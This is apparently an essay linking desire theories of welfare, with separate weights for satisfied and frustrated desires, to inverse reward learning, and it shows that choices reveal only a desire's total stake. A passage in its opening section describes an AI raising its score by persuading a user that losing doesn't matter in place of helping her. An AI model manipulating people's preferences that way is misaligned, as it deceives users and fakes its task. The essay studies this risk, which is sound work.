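# Unequal weights for satisfied and frustrated desires: how a machine would learn them, and the risk of manipulation

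## Desire theories, preference learning and the question that joins them

A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a life go well or badly for the person living it. According to desire theories, people do well by getting what they want and badly by not getting it. Inverse reward learning is a group of artificial intelligence methods for working out what a person is trying to achieve from how they behave. Both subjects are relevant to any machine meant to serve people's desires, because it needs some measure of how much each desire matters and has little to go on except what people do and say.

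### The simple desire theory

In the handbook chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), Heathwood states the simplest form of the theory, which is that getting what they want is good in itself for people and not getting it is bad in itself for them. The stronger the desire, the better it is for them to satisfy it and the worse it is for them if it is frustrated, and Heathwood expects most or all desire theorists to agree on that. They agree less about duration, so it remains open whether a desire held for thirty years should count for more than an equally strong one that began today.

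Desire theorists claim that satisfying a desire is good in itself, meaning good for a person regardless of what it leads to. Pallies illustrates the term in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* with a massage, which is good for a person only because it causes a pleasant experience, while the experience is good in itself.

On standard versions of the theory, a desire is satisfied exactly when the desired thing happens. The person need not feel satisfied or even know that it happened. If a gardener wants her tulips to survive the winter, their survival is good for her even before she goes out to look. Welfare on this view depends partly on facts outside the person's head, so a machine that tracked only smiles and complaints would not be tracking welfare.

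A desire theorist can score a whole life by adding up the satisfactions and subtracting the frustrations, or by asking which whole life the person most wants to lead. The two methods can give different results, because a person may prefer a life with less satisfaction. Only the adding method needs a weight for each desire.

Economists adopted the theory early in the twentieth century, for a reason that is relevant to machines. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still held that welfare consisted of states of mind, but he needed something measurable, so he proposed to measure those states indirectly, through desires and aversions expressed in money. Later welfare economists dropped the states of mind and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. A person's choices, which Pigou could treat as a sign of how well the person was doing, then became evidence of what doing well consists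 of for that person, so far as choices reveal preferences at all.

Much of the theory's appeal comes from a thought Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, that it is hard to believe we can benefit a woman by giving her things she does not care about and never will. Critics answer that some desires seem not to count, such as a man's longing for a slice of cherry pie when he doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many theorists respond by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Heathwood has defended a different reply that leaves the theory unchanged. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because the illness that follows frustrates many of his other desires. This reply works only if those frustrations outweigh the satisfaction of his desire for the pie.

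Philosophers have written much less about frustration than about satisfaction. On what Pallies calls the "basic desire view", satisfying a desire is good for a person and frustrating it is bad for them, each in proportion to the desire's strength. The full desire-fulfilment theory adds that nothing else is good or bad in itself for anyone. Questions about weights already arise for the basic view, so they also concern readers who think that pleasure or knowledge matters too. Pallies sets aside the dispute over which desires count by assuming that every desire in the examples passes whatever test the right theory imposes, and the examples below rest on the same assumption.

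### Two weights for one desire

Pruss (2024), in *Desire-fulfillment theories of wellbeing*, gives the example of a philosopher who would like to win a pickleball tournament. Winning would be a treat, but not winning would be no great loss.

Suppose three members of a club enter such a tournament and differ only as follows. Irene wants to win, and wins. Judith wants to win just as much, and loses. Nora came to keep a friend company and does not care where she finishes. Nora's position is the *indifference baseline*, the state of not having the desire, which is zero on the scale. The *satisfaction weight*, s, is how much better off a person is with a satisfied desire than without the desire, which here is the distance from Nora up to Irene. The *frustration weight*, f, is how much worse off a person is with a frustrated desire than without the desire, which here is the distance from Nora down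 to Judith.

Let s be 5 and f be 1, where only their relative sizes matter. Irene then scores +5, Nora 0 and Judith −1. The difference between having the desire satisfied and having it frustrated, called the *stake*, is s + f, or 6.

Winning cannot serve as the zero point, although a player who has just lost will naturally compare her day with the day she would have had as champion. By that comparison, Judith is down 6. Pallies, who also compares a satisfied, a frustrated and an indifferent person, points out that satisfaction makes no difference when it is the baseline. Every desire would then seem to have only a frustration weight, and the question of whether some desires really are lopsided would have a trivial answer.

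The comparison also leaves out side effects, because the f of 1 covers only the frustration of this one desire. If Judith's defeat spoils her sleep or frustrates a separate wish to impress her brother, those are further harms with their own weights.

A desire whose two weights differ is an *asymmetrical desire*. Pruss thinks that the gain is larger than the loss in the tournament case, but that for really important desires, such as the desire to have friends, the loss may be at least as large as the gain. He suggests giving every desire a separate weight for each outcome. Suppose Judith's desire to keep a certain friend has an s of 2 and an f of 4. Its stake is 6, the same as that of her desire to win.

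The stake is close to what people ordinarily mean by the strength of a desire. Pallies imagines a spirit that will grant clear skies for a fee. Delight at the sun and dread of the clouds both make a person willing to pay more, so strength seems to be roughly the sum of the two attitudes, and the fee is a rough measure of it. If a spirit sold Judith a guaranteed victory in place of a guaranteed defeat, the fee she would pay would likewise depend on the stake, but it would not show how the stake divides into s and f.

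### Learning a reward function from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ramachandran and Amir set out the standard form of these problems in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The world is always in one of a set of *states*, and in each state the machine can take one of a set of *actions*. Each pairing of state and action has a probability of leading to each possible next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward of 10 after two steps counts as 10 × γ². A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward.

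A club player's season fits the form well enough. Her states might be "fresh", "tired", "injured" and "champion", and her actions might be to practise, rest or compete. Practising while tired carries some chance of injury. Anyone who knew those chances and her reward function could calculate what she ought to do each week.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward function from known behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given records of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, records of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then supplied procedures for solving it. *Inverse reward learning* is the wider term for inferring from any sort of behaviour the reward function it appears to pursue.

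An engineer writing a self-driving car's reward function by hand would have to list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander describes the alternative of collecting data from human drivers and estimating the weights that their driving implies. A machine could instead copy the drivers directly, but a reward function carries over to new conditions, as Ramachandran and Amir note, because the machine can use it to work out a new policy when the environment changes.

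Researchers saw from the start that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. Researchers therefore add assumptions, and the most important are about how people choose.

People do not always take the best option open to them. The usual way to allow for this is the *Boltzmann rule*, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made the basis of a general account of reward learning:

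P(a) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exact probability is the exponential for a divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is better by their own standards. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

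Suppose Judith can enter one of two tournaments. She has a 1 in 2 chance of winning the local one and a 1 in 3 chance of winning the regional one, and she would be equally glad to win either. Suppose also, and this is a large assumption, that her reward function matches her welfare, so that a win is worth +5 and a loss −1.

- The local tournament has an expected reward of (1/2 × 5) − (1/2 × 1) = 2.
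- The regional tournament has an expected reward of (1/3 × 5) − (2/3 × 1) = 1.

With β at 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability that she enters the local tournament is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. With β at 3 it rises to about 95%, and with β at 0 it is 50%. With two options, the probability depends only on β and the difference between the two expected rewards.

A learner uses the rule in reverse. It begins with a probability for each candidate reward function and raises the probability of those that made the observed choice likely. Suppose a learner is given Judith's chances of winning, fixes β at 1, and initially assigns 50% to each of two hypotheses, that winning matters to her as above and that she does not care about it. If she did not care, she would enter the local tournament half the time. If she enters it once, the probability that winning matters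 to her rises from 50% to about 59%. If she enters it on five separate Saturdays, the probability reaches about 87%.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to behaviour that hardly looks like a choice. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. The rule has a long history outside robotics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists its other names, including the multinomial logit model and, for choices between two options, the Bradley–Terry model.

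Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the survey's subject, is now a common way to tune chatbots. It learns from people's stated preferences between outputs, which *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) contrasts with the expert demonstrations used in inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods usually assume the same rule for how people choose. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still describe the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model and report that developers typically fix β at one value for every annotator and comparison.

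They object to the fixed value because it treats human error as even, directionless noise, when many errors lean one way. For instance, people react more to losses than to gains of the same size, which can look much like a large frustration weight to an observer. They propose lowering β for any comparison that a language model rates as likely to reflect a bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that utility functions don't capture everything in human motivation, however well one models the noise.

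### The question in three steps

If the simple desire theory of welfare is right and a single measure of strength fixes both weights, anyone who knows how strongly Judith wants something knows how much getting it would benefit her and how much not getting it would harm her. If Pruss is right that each desire has two weights, knowing its strength is not enough to know both. Judith's desire to win the tournament and her desire to keep her friend have equal stakes, yet losing the friend would put her four times as far below the baseline as losing the tournament.

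A machine built to serve her would then need both numbers. Since nobody can tell it what they are, it would have to infer them from what she does, such as which tournaments she enters, what she pays for, and which of two suggestions she prefers. The second step is to ask whether this behavior provides enough information to estimate s and f separately.

The third concerns what the machine can do with the weights it has learned. So far Judith's desires have stayed fixed while the machine learned about them, but a system that talks with her every day could also change them. If the machine's score depends on the weights she has afterwards, it could raise that score by coaching her to win more often, which might take months, or by persuading her that defeat doesn't matter, which might take an afternoon. The persuasion would lower f without winning her any matches. Carroll, Foote and colleagues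 (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, repeat a more general worry from earlier work, that systems optimised to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

A desire theorist cannot dismiss the easier course out of hand, because the theory implies that if Judith loses, she is better off not minding. Heathwood lists two related cases among the unsettled objections to the theory: people who limit their desires to what they can get, and people who want a silly gadget because of subliminal advertising.

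## How desire theories count frustration

Pruss explains why a desire theory can't do without the frustration weight. Without it, getting what one wants would count as a gain but not getting it would count as nothing, so Judith, who lost the tournament, would be exactly as well off as Nora, who never cared about it. A person should then acquire every possible desire, because some would come true and the rest would do no harm. Judith should want to win every tournament in the country and also want to lose every one, since one desire in each pair is bound to come true.

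So frustration has to count as a loss. If that loss were always the same size as the gain from satisfaction, each desire would need only one weight. The tournament and friendship examples suggest that the sizes can differ, so Pruss gives each desire two weights. A theorist can still score a life by adding gains and subtracting losses. On this proposal, a desire's two weights are just a fact of psychology, but Pruss does not explain what about a person makes one weight large and the other small.

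### Why no fixed ratio fits

On the basic desire view, the weights for satisfaction and frustration are both proportional to the desire's strength, but they need not be equal. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* distinguishes three versions of the view, using the example of a strong desire and one a fifth as strong. Pallies gives figures for the equal and optimistic versions. The figures in the pessimistic row follow from the description of that version, on which frustration matters five times as much as satisfaction.

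| Version | Strong desire satisfied | Strong desire frustrated | Weak desire satisfied | Weak desire frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +5 | −5 | +1 | −1 |
| Optimistic | +25 | −5 | +5 | −1 |
| Pessimistic | +5 | −25 | +1 | −5 |

Each version uses the same ratio of s to f for every desire. Pallies argues that no single ratio can be right, because satisfaction matters more than frustration for some desires and less for others.

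In one example, three people called Anne walk to work. Two of them hate the thought of ants crawling all over them, and the third doesn't mind either way. A scientist spills a bucket of ants on one of the two who mind, which leaves her much worse off than the indifferent Anne. The other Anne who minds never meets an ant. She has what she wants but takes it for granted, and Pallies thinks she is at most slightly better off than the indifferent Anne. The indifferent Anne would naturally feel very sorry for the one with ants on her, but it would be strange for her to feel very glad for the one without. In rough numbers, the desire to be free of ants has an s of 1 and an f of 5.

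With a desire to appear on television, by contrast, satisfaction counts for more than frustration. Of three men called Trevor, two daydream happily about giving an interview and the third has no interest in it. If a reporter interviews one of the dreamers in the street, he is much better off than the indifferent Trevor. The other dreamer walks to work as usual and is not upset, so he is at most slightly worse off. Here s is about 5 and f is about 1.

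Pallies warns against taking the numbers too seriously, but the argument depends only on their order. If the television desire is stronger, frustrating it should be worse than frustrating the ants desire, but it is much less bad. If the ants desire is stronger, satisfying it should be better than satisfying the television desire, and it isn't. If the two desires are equally strong, their weights should match, and they don't.

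A defender of the basic desire view might insist that the two desires do have the same weights. Pallies replies that every way of filling in the figures goes wrong:

- If s is large for both, people could make themselves much better off by dreading remote disasters that never happen. Someone who developed a terror of open spaces would benefit from it every day she stayed at home.
- If f is large for both, idle daydreams about television do serious harm.
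- If s and f are both small, it hardly matters to a person whether one of their greatest hopes or greatest fears comes true.

The defender can also say that both desires are weak only because ants and interviews are remote possibilities, and that they would become strong in both directions if the possibilities came close. Pallies answers with cases of mistaken belief. A man passing a shop window sees himself on a television screen and thinks he is being broadcast, but the screen is only showing a live picture of the street. For that moment he vividly wants to be on television and is not, yet if he laughs at his mistake and walks on, it is hard to believe that the frustration did him serious harm. In the second case, someone wakes from a bad dream, feels the sheets tickle and briefly takes them for ants. Their vivid desire to be free of ants is satisfied, but they seem hardly better off for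 it.

All of this depends on judgements about who is better off than whom, and a committed defender of the basic view could reject them. But rejecting just one would not save the view for every ratio, because the judgement they need to reject depends on the ratio they favour.

### Attraction and aversion

Pallies explains the asymmetry by dividing desire into two attitudes, attraction and aversion. Attraction is regarding something positively, as people do when they look forward to a film, and aversion is regarding something negatively, as they do when they dread a trip to the dump. Most desires, such as the wish for clear skies, contain some of each.

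According to Pallies, getting what one is attracted to is good in proportion to the attraction, but missing it is not bad. Getting what one is averse to is bad in proportion to the aversion, but escaping it is not good. The weight s is then the strength of the attraction in a desire, and the weight f is the strength of the aversion. The desire to be on television combines a strong attraction with a little aversion, and the desire to be free of ants is the reverse.

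This supplies the explanation that Pruss left out. Pallies describes attraction and aversion in purely psychological terms, so the explanation is not empty, as it would be if "attraction" merely meant whatever makes satisfaction good for people. On this account, the two attitudes probably differ in that attraction involves pleasure in anticipating something and aversion involves displeasure.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan considered a separate negative attitude in 2014 and tentatively rejected it. He worried that a person could be both attracted and averse to the same feature of the same thing, which would then be both good and bad in itself for that person. Pallies doesn't find this very troubling. Someone about to share a long car ride with an old school friend may have mixed feelings because they no longer have much to talk about, and the ride may well be both good and bad for him. Pallies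 suggests that good and bad may mix like white and black pigment instead of cancelling out like positive and negative numbers. This would be a problem for anyone who wants to score a life by addition, which requires gains and losses to offset each other.

Pallies also has replies for readers who share Kagan's worry. The mixed feelings might have different objects, such as the nostalgic conversations and the awkward ones. Or the good thing might be the ride combined with the attraction to it, and the bad thing the ride combined with the aversion, so that no single state of affairs is both. The basic desire view also has this difficulty, because a person can want something and also want it not to happen. Kagan thought this less serious, since only an irrational person would have both desires. Pallies doubts that this matters, because if nothing can be both good and bad in itself for a person,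 this should be as true of irrational people as of rational ones.

Wayne Sumner, another philosopher of welfare, doubted in 2020 that desire and aversion are two different attitudes. The same person can be described as wanting no rain this afternoon, wanting a dry afternoon, or being averse to rain. The same weather would satisfy the person under each description, so Sumner thought the word "aversion" added nothing. Pallies replies that dreading clouds and delighting in clear skies are plainly different, even though the same sky suits both. Rain puts the person who dreads clouds far below the baseline, while sunshine puts the person who delights in it far above. Pallies adds that their attitudes beforehand matter in their own right, not only how they will feel once they see the weather.

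### Heathwood's four views

Kagan also doubted that frustration is a *robust bad*, something bad in its own right and not merely worse than some alternative. A theory of welfare needs robust bads to explain how a life can be worse than neutral. Pain is a robust bad, but the absence of pleasure is merely worse than pleasure. Kagan suspected that a frustrated desire is like the absence of pleasure, in which case every frustration weight would be zero.

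Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, answers by comparing two sunless days. On the first you do not care whether it is sunny, and on the second you want it to be. The first day is neutral for you, since you neither get nor miss anything you want. The second seems worse, and whatever is worse than neutral must contain something bad in its own right. Kagan compared the frustrated desire with a satisfied one, whereas Heathwood compares it with having no desire, the indifference baseline.

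Heathwood does not conclude that the frustration itself is the bad thing, only that it is a plausible candidate. He distinguishes four views of what is bad for people if satisfying desires is good for them:

- On the Frustration View, the only such bad is wanting something that does not happen.
- On the Aversion View, the only such bad is being averse to something that does happen.
- On the Pluralist View, both are bad, each in its own right.
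- On the Deflationary View, these are two descriptions of one thing, because being averse to something simply is wanting it not to happen.

The Deflationary View would dissolve the dispute, but it depends on the claim that being averse to something is just wanting it not to happen. Heathwood once accepted that claim and now rejects it because of an argument about simple minds. A creature might be able to perceive what is in front of it but unable to think about anything that isn't happening. If it tastes something foul, it is averse to the taste, but it cannot want the taste to stop, because that would require it to conceive of the taste's absence. Aversion must therefore be something other than wanting a thing not to happen.

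The same creature counts against the Frustration View. If tasting something it likes is good for it, tasting something it is averse to is surely bad for it, even though this frustrates none of its desires. The argument works only if desires are feelings of attraction. Heathwood grants that the Deflationary View is correct if desires are dispositions to act.

Heathwood also argues that the Aversion View fits more naturally with the claim that satisfying desires is good. Theorists usually expect the opposite of something good for people to be bad for them. The opposite of being tall is being short, which is more than not being tall. Similarly, he thinks the opposite of wanting something that happens is being averse to something that happens.

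That leaves the Pluralist View, which Heathwood admits is stronger than he first thought. He tests it by imagining someone who wants something but does not mind its absence. A train passenger hears a rumour that the company will be giving away free beer. She would love one, but will not be at all disappointed if the rumour is false, and it is false. Heathwood is first inclined to say that she is worse off than a passenger who had no interest in beer. This favours the Pluralist View, because she is not averse to anything that has happened. But he suspects that people find her state of mind so unusual that they unknowingly imagine her minding a little.

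Heathwood finds some evidence for that suspicion in the parallel case of aversion. If frustrating a desire is bad in itself, then escaping something one is averse to should be good in itself. Heathwood dislikes the feeling of a shirt tag on the back of his neck. When he isn't feeling one, he is still averse to the feeling, but he takes no pleasure in its absence. He is confident that he is then no better off than someone who does not mind shirt tags. This makes it seem more plausible to him that the passenger is no worse off for wanting the beer.

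A Pluralist could still accept two kinds of bad and only one kind of good. Heathwood finds this contrived. This position also seems to count one misfortune twice whenever a person both wants a sunny day and is averse to not getting one. He therefore prefers the Aversion View, but he says the question is not settled and reasonable people may disagree about the beer example.

Pallies's examples do not settle the matter either, because, as Heathwood points out in a note, a Pluralist View with unequal weights can accommodate them. On such a view, frustrating an attraction is bad, but less bad than satisfying it is good, and escaping an aversion is good, but less good than suffering it is bad. If the smaller effect is one fifth of the larger, a pure attraction of strength 5 has an s of 5 and an f of 1, as in the television example, and a pure aversion of strength 5 has an s of 1 and an f of 5,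 as in the ants example. Pallies reaches the same numbers by mixing a strong attitude with a weak one of the opposite kind. The two accounts disagree only about people who have one attitude with no trace of the other, so choosing between them depends on odd cases like the beer and the shirt tag.

### Frustration that does not bother a person

Kelley reaches the Aversion View more directly in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*. Desire theorists generally believe that nothing can be good in itself for people if they are indifferent to it. For example, if a man called Henry learns a great deal about insects from a textbook but has no interest in this knowledge, a desire theorist will doubt that it is good for him. Kelley argues that the same reasoning should apply to harms. Under Kelley's *dissonance constraint*, something can be bad in itself for a person only if that person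 has a negative attitude towards it. The Frustration View violates this constraint because wanting something is a positive attitude, and people can fail to get what they want without having a negative attitude towards the failure.

Kelley's main example is Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect. He has worked hard and paid for expensive training, but he lacks the ability and now knows that he will never be one. This seems bad for him, as the Frustration View implies, but most readers will assume that he is unhappy about it. Suppose instead that he still wants this just as much but is completely at peace with never becoming an architect. He misses out on the benefit of satisfying his desire, but Kelley no longer thinks that anything bad in itself has happened to him. Since the verdict changes when Jason's desire stays the same but he has no aversion to never being an architect, Kelley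 concludes that the aversion was responsible for the harm in the first case.

Kelley's cases are another reply to Sumner. In a place where it rains nearly every day, someone can hope for a dry picnic, be delighted if she gets one, and not mind at all if it rains. She desires dry weather but has no aversion to rain. A critic might object that real people always have at least a slight aversion to missing what they want. Kelley answers that a theory of welfare should cover every possible person, not just actual ones. Even if desire and aversion always occurred together, the theorist would still have to say which of them explained the harm.

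Kelley and Heathwood reach the same conclusion but disagree about some of the evidence. In an example of Sumner's, a person is content with a decent bottle of wine but would rather be drinking a finer one. Kelley asks how lacking the finer wine could be bad for her if it doesn't bother her. Heathwood removes both wines from the example and compares a person who wishes for the fine wine with a person who has no desire for wine. He thinks the one who wishes for it seems worse off. He also wonders whether Kelley's appeal to the dissonance constraint, made in earlier work, begs the question. That worry is fair, because a Pluralist who thinks that unwelcome events and missing goods are both bad has already denied that every harm needs a negative attitude, and will want more than an analogy with benefits before accepting that claim.

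If Kelley is right, f measures only how much a person minds not getting what they want, so it can fall to zero even if they still want it just as much.

### The feelings that come with desires

In *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, Fanciullo argues against the idea that desire is responsible only for what is good for people and aversion only for what is bad for them. Each attitude produces both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. People who are attracted to something feel joy when they think they are getting it and disappointment when they think they are not. People who are averse to something feel anxiety or dread when they expect it and relief when they think they have escaped it. These feelings depend on what people believe, true or false. A traveller may feel relieved because she thinks she has reached the airport on time, when her plane has already left.

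To show that the feelings matter, Fanciullo imagines several one-day lives. In the baseline life, a person stares at a wall and feels nothing. Fanciullo judges that a day of joy or relief would be better than this, and a day of dread or disappointment would be worse. So attraction can lead to disappointment, which is bad, and aversion can lead to relief, which is good.

A defender of the Aversion View can agree and say that disappointment is bad because people are averse to feeling it. Fanciullo thinks this leads to a regress. Suppose a woman is disappointed to learn that there will be no pizza tonight. On this view, her disappointment is bad for her only if she is averse to it. She knows she is feeling it, so this aversion should make her anxious. But people who are disappointed about pizza are not usually anxious too. And if she were anxious, the anxiety would be bad for her only if she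 were averse to that as well, which would make her more anxious still, and so on. Fanciullo raises a parallel problem for relief, which would be good only if the person also desired it, and would then have to come with joy.

The regress arises only if every aversion produces anxiety whenever a person knows that the unwelcome thing is happening. This is open to doubt, since someone who dislikes a smell she is smelling may feel disgusted without feeling anxious. Fanciullo also notes that a desire theorist might avoid the regress by claiming that to feel disappointed is simply to see one's desire as frustrated, and to feel relieved is simply to see oneself as having escaped something. No further aversion or desire would then be necessary. But welfare would depend on how things seem to people, so the gardener's tulips could no longer benefit her before she went out to look at them.

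How much this affects the two weights depends on whether the weights include feelings. Pallies treats crushing disappointment as a further effect of a frustrated desire, one that is bad for the person but that f does not include. A theorist who includes disappointment will assign some frustration weight to any desire whose frustration is likely to disappoint, even if the desire contains no aversion.

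### When a desire is worth having

Whatever explains the two weights, they determine how likely satisfaction must be before a person is better off having the desire than lacking it. Pruss gives no formula for this, but one follows from the proposal. Let q be the chance that a person who has the desire will satisfy it. She is better off by s with probability q and worse off by f with probability 1 − q. The expected value of having the desire, compared with the indifference baseline, is therefore

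V = qs − (1 − q)f

Rearranging gives V = q(s + f) − f, which is the chance of satisfaction multiplied by the stake, minus the frustration weight. V is greater than zero exactly when

q > f / (s + f)

The fraction on the right is the *break-even chance*. Like the weights themselves, the calculation leaves out side effects.

The ants desire, with an s of 1 and an f of 5, has a break-even chance of 5/6. The television desire, with an s of 5 and an f of 1, has a break-even chance of 1/6. The stake is 6 in both cases, so if strength is roughly the stake, equally strong desires can need very different chances of satisfaction to be worth having. The same is true of Judith's two desires. Her desire to win the tournament has the same weights as the television desire, so it is worth having if her chance of winning is better than 1/6. Her desire to keep her friend has an s of 2 and an f of 4, so its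 break-even chance is 2/3. If each desire has an even chance of being satisfied, V is +2 for the tournament desire and −1 for the friendship desire.

If both weights are proportional to a desire's strength, their ratio is fixed and every desire has the same break-even chance. That chance is 1/2 on the equal version, 1/6 on the version Pallies calls optimistic, and 5/6 on the pessimistic one. Pallies argues, in effect, that the break-even chance varies from desire to desire.

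Most people are unlikely to face a bucket of ants or get a television interview. With a 99% chance of avoiding ants, V for the ants desire is 0.99 − 0.05, or +0.94. With a 1% chance of an interview, V for the television desire is 0.05 − 0.99, or −0.94. On a literal reading, people gain a little by dreading ants and lose a little by dreaming of television. Pallies allows for slight effects of this kind. These effects disappear if the attitudes are pure, because a pure aversion has an s of 0 and a pure attraction has an f of 0.

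But on the Aversion View, a pure attraction has a break-even chance of 0, so any chance of satisfaction, however small, makes it worth having. This brings back the problem that Pruss began with, because a person would do well to acquire every attraction she could, provided she never minded missing anything. Pruss derives a similar strategy for living well from the two weights, which is to collect desires with a large s and a small f and reshape existing ones to match, but objects that it would make people worse friends. The Frustration View and the Pluralist View limit this strategy, since on those views every frustrated desire makes a person worse off.

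### If satisfaction adds nothing

Counting frustration makes it unwise to acquire desires at random, but a person can still gain by acquiring desires that are certain to be satisfied. Suppose Judith comes to want Mars to have two moons, which it does. Since q is 1, V equals s, so on this theory she is better off. She could gain again by coming to want each fact in an encyclopedia to be true, though few people would think that this did her any good.

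Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends *antifrustrationism*, the view that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as not having the preference. The satisfaction weight is 0 for every desire, and only frustration affects how well off people are. On Pallies's account this is true of pure aversions, while Fehige's view covers all preferences. Pallies even suggests that the Buddhist advice to give up desire is sound if it concerns aversion, and notes that the term in Buddhist texts, *taṇhā*, is closer to "craving".

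One argument for antifrustrationism is based on what a person's preferences give her reason to choose. Suppose three outcomes are alike except that in the first Judith wants to win and wins, in the second she wants to win and loses, and in the third she never wants to win. Her desire gives her a reason to choose the first over the second, and choosing the second would be irrational. It gives her no reason to choose the first over the third, because in the third she has no unmet desire. The argument concludes that the first and third are equally good and that the second is worse than either. The weak point is the inference from "no reason to choose" to "equally good". Even if Judith's desire to win gives her no reason to have that desire, something else might.

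If s is 0, the formula becomes V = −(1 − q)f, and the break-even chance is f/f, or 1. Creating a desire in someone therefore never benefits them in itself, and it does no harm only if the desire is certain to be satisfied. A new desire can still be useful, for instance by helping them satisfy desires they already have.

Antifrustrationism protects people's existing desires because no number of new satisfactions can make up for frustrating one. On views where satisfying new desires is good for people, anyone who frustrates one of Judith's present desires can compensate her by giving her enough new desires, whether or not she wants them, and satisfying those. But antifrustrationism protects existing desires less in other ways, because removing a desire that might go unsatisfied always counts as an improvement in itself, and preventing a new desire that would be badly frustrated can matter more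 than fully satisfying an old one.

The main objection concerns how the view scores whole lives and worlds. A life in which every desire was satisfied would score 0, the same as a life without desires or no life at all. A life with a thousand great satisfactions and one small frustration would score below 0. According to the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia, critics therefore object that the view may rank an empty world above one whose inhabitants have moderate pleasure and minor suffering.

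The Center for Reducing Suffering, an organisation that studies antifrustrationism and similar views, points out that antifrustrationists can count a premature death as bad for a person when it frustrates what that person wanted. This covers people who already exist and have plans, but it does not answer the objection about the empty world, where nobody has plans to frustrate.

Pallies's television case is also evidence against antifrustrationism, and it does not involve empty worlds. If satisfaction adds nothing, Trevor is no better off getting his interview than he would be if he had never cared about television. Someone who finds that hard to believe, but also thinks that Judith gains nothing from the moons of Mars, could hold that some desires do not count towards welfare and keep a positive s for those that do.

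## What choices reveal about the two weights

Judith wants to win the tournament, so she practises, pays a coach and enters the events that suit her game. All of this raises her chance of getting something she already wants. A machine that watches her can work out how large her stake in winning is, but not how that stake divides into s and f. Neither Pruss nor Pallies states this limit, though it follows in one step from the formula for the value of having a desire.

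### The stake without the split

Someone who has a desire and a chance q of satisfying it is better off than someone without the desire by V = q(s + f) − f. If she raises the chance by Δ, V goes up by

V(q + Δ) − V(q) = Δ(s + f)

The term −f occurs in both values, so the subtraction removes it and only the stake remains.

The ants and television desires show how much this can hide. Suppose Anne, who hates the thought of ants, can take either of two streets to work. She has a 90% chance of avoiding the scientist's bucket on one and a 60% chance on the other. Trevor, who dreams of being on television, can also take either of two streets, with a 90% chance of meeting the reporter on one and a 60% chance on the other. Both follow the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, choose according to their own welfare, and care about nothing else about the walk.

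| | Anne (s = 1, f = 5) | Trevor (s = 5, f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at a 90% chance | +0.4 | +4.4 |
| Value at a 60% chance | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Difference | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Probability of taking the better street | 86% | 86% |

Anne is lower on the scale with the better street than Trevor is with the worse one, yet the two choose in exactly the same way. This holds for other values of β and for longer lists of streets, because a constant added to every option cancels out of the Boltzmann rule.

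The same limit applies to the learner that watched Judith enter the local tournament on five Saturdays. It came to assign an 87% probability to the hypothesis that winning matters to her, with an s of 5 and an f of 1. The probability would have been the same if the hypothesis had used an s of 1 and an f of 5. If the learner had considered both versions, and had started with the first three times as likely as the second, that ratio would be unchanged after a thousand Saturdays.

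Payments don't separate the two weights either, because delight and dread both raise the fee a person would pay, as in Pallies's example of the spirit. If £10 is worth 1 on the welfare scale to both Anne and Trevor, each would pay up to £18 to take the better street instead of the worse one, and up to £60 to turn certain frustration into certain satisfaction.

For many purposes, a machine needs to know only the stake. If it can help Judith with only one of two desires she already has, it should compare Δ(s + f) for each, and how the sum is split between s and f doesn't matter. The stake also limits the weights, because if neither is negative, neither can be larger than their sum. The split matters when a machine has to compare having a desire with not having it.

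### Why more data does not help

The same cancellation happens with any reward function. If a person's choices do not affect her desires, a term that depends only on which desires she has adds the same total to everything she could do, so none of her choices change. Replacing the ants weights with the television weights is a change of this kind because it adds 4 to both rewards, raising the reward for satisfaction from +1 to +5 and the reward for frustration from −5 to −1.

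A reward function is *partially identifiable* when several reward functions would fit a person's behaviour equally well, no matter how much of that behaviour was recorded. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions fit equally well for several kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They found that two types of change to the reward function do not affect the behaviour of someone who follows the Boltzmann rule.

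One is *potential shaping*, which gives every state a number Φ and changes the reward for each step to

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Potential shaping in effect adds a bonus when a person arrives in a state and subtracts it when they leave. Over a course of action, these additions and subtractions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(starting state). The person can't change their starting state, so their choices stay the same. Adding 4 to the reward at every step is potential shaping with the same Φ everywhere. If γ is 0.9, a Φ of −40 gives 0.9 × (−40) + 40, which is 4. When desires change on their own, as some do with age, a Φ that varies with the person's desires has the same effect on average.

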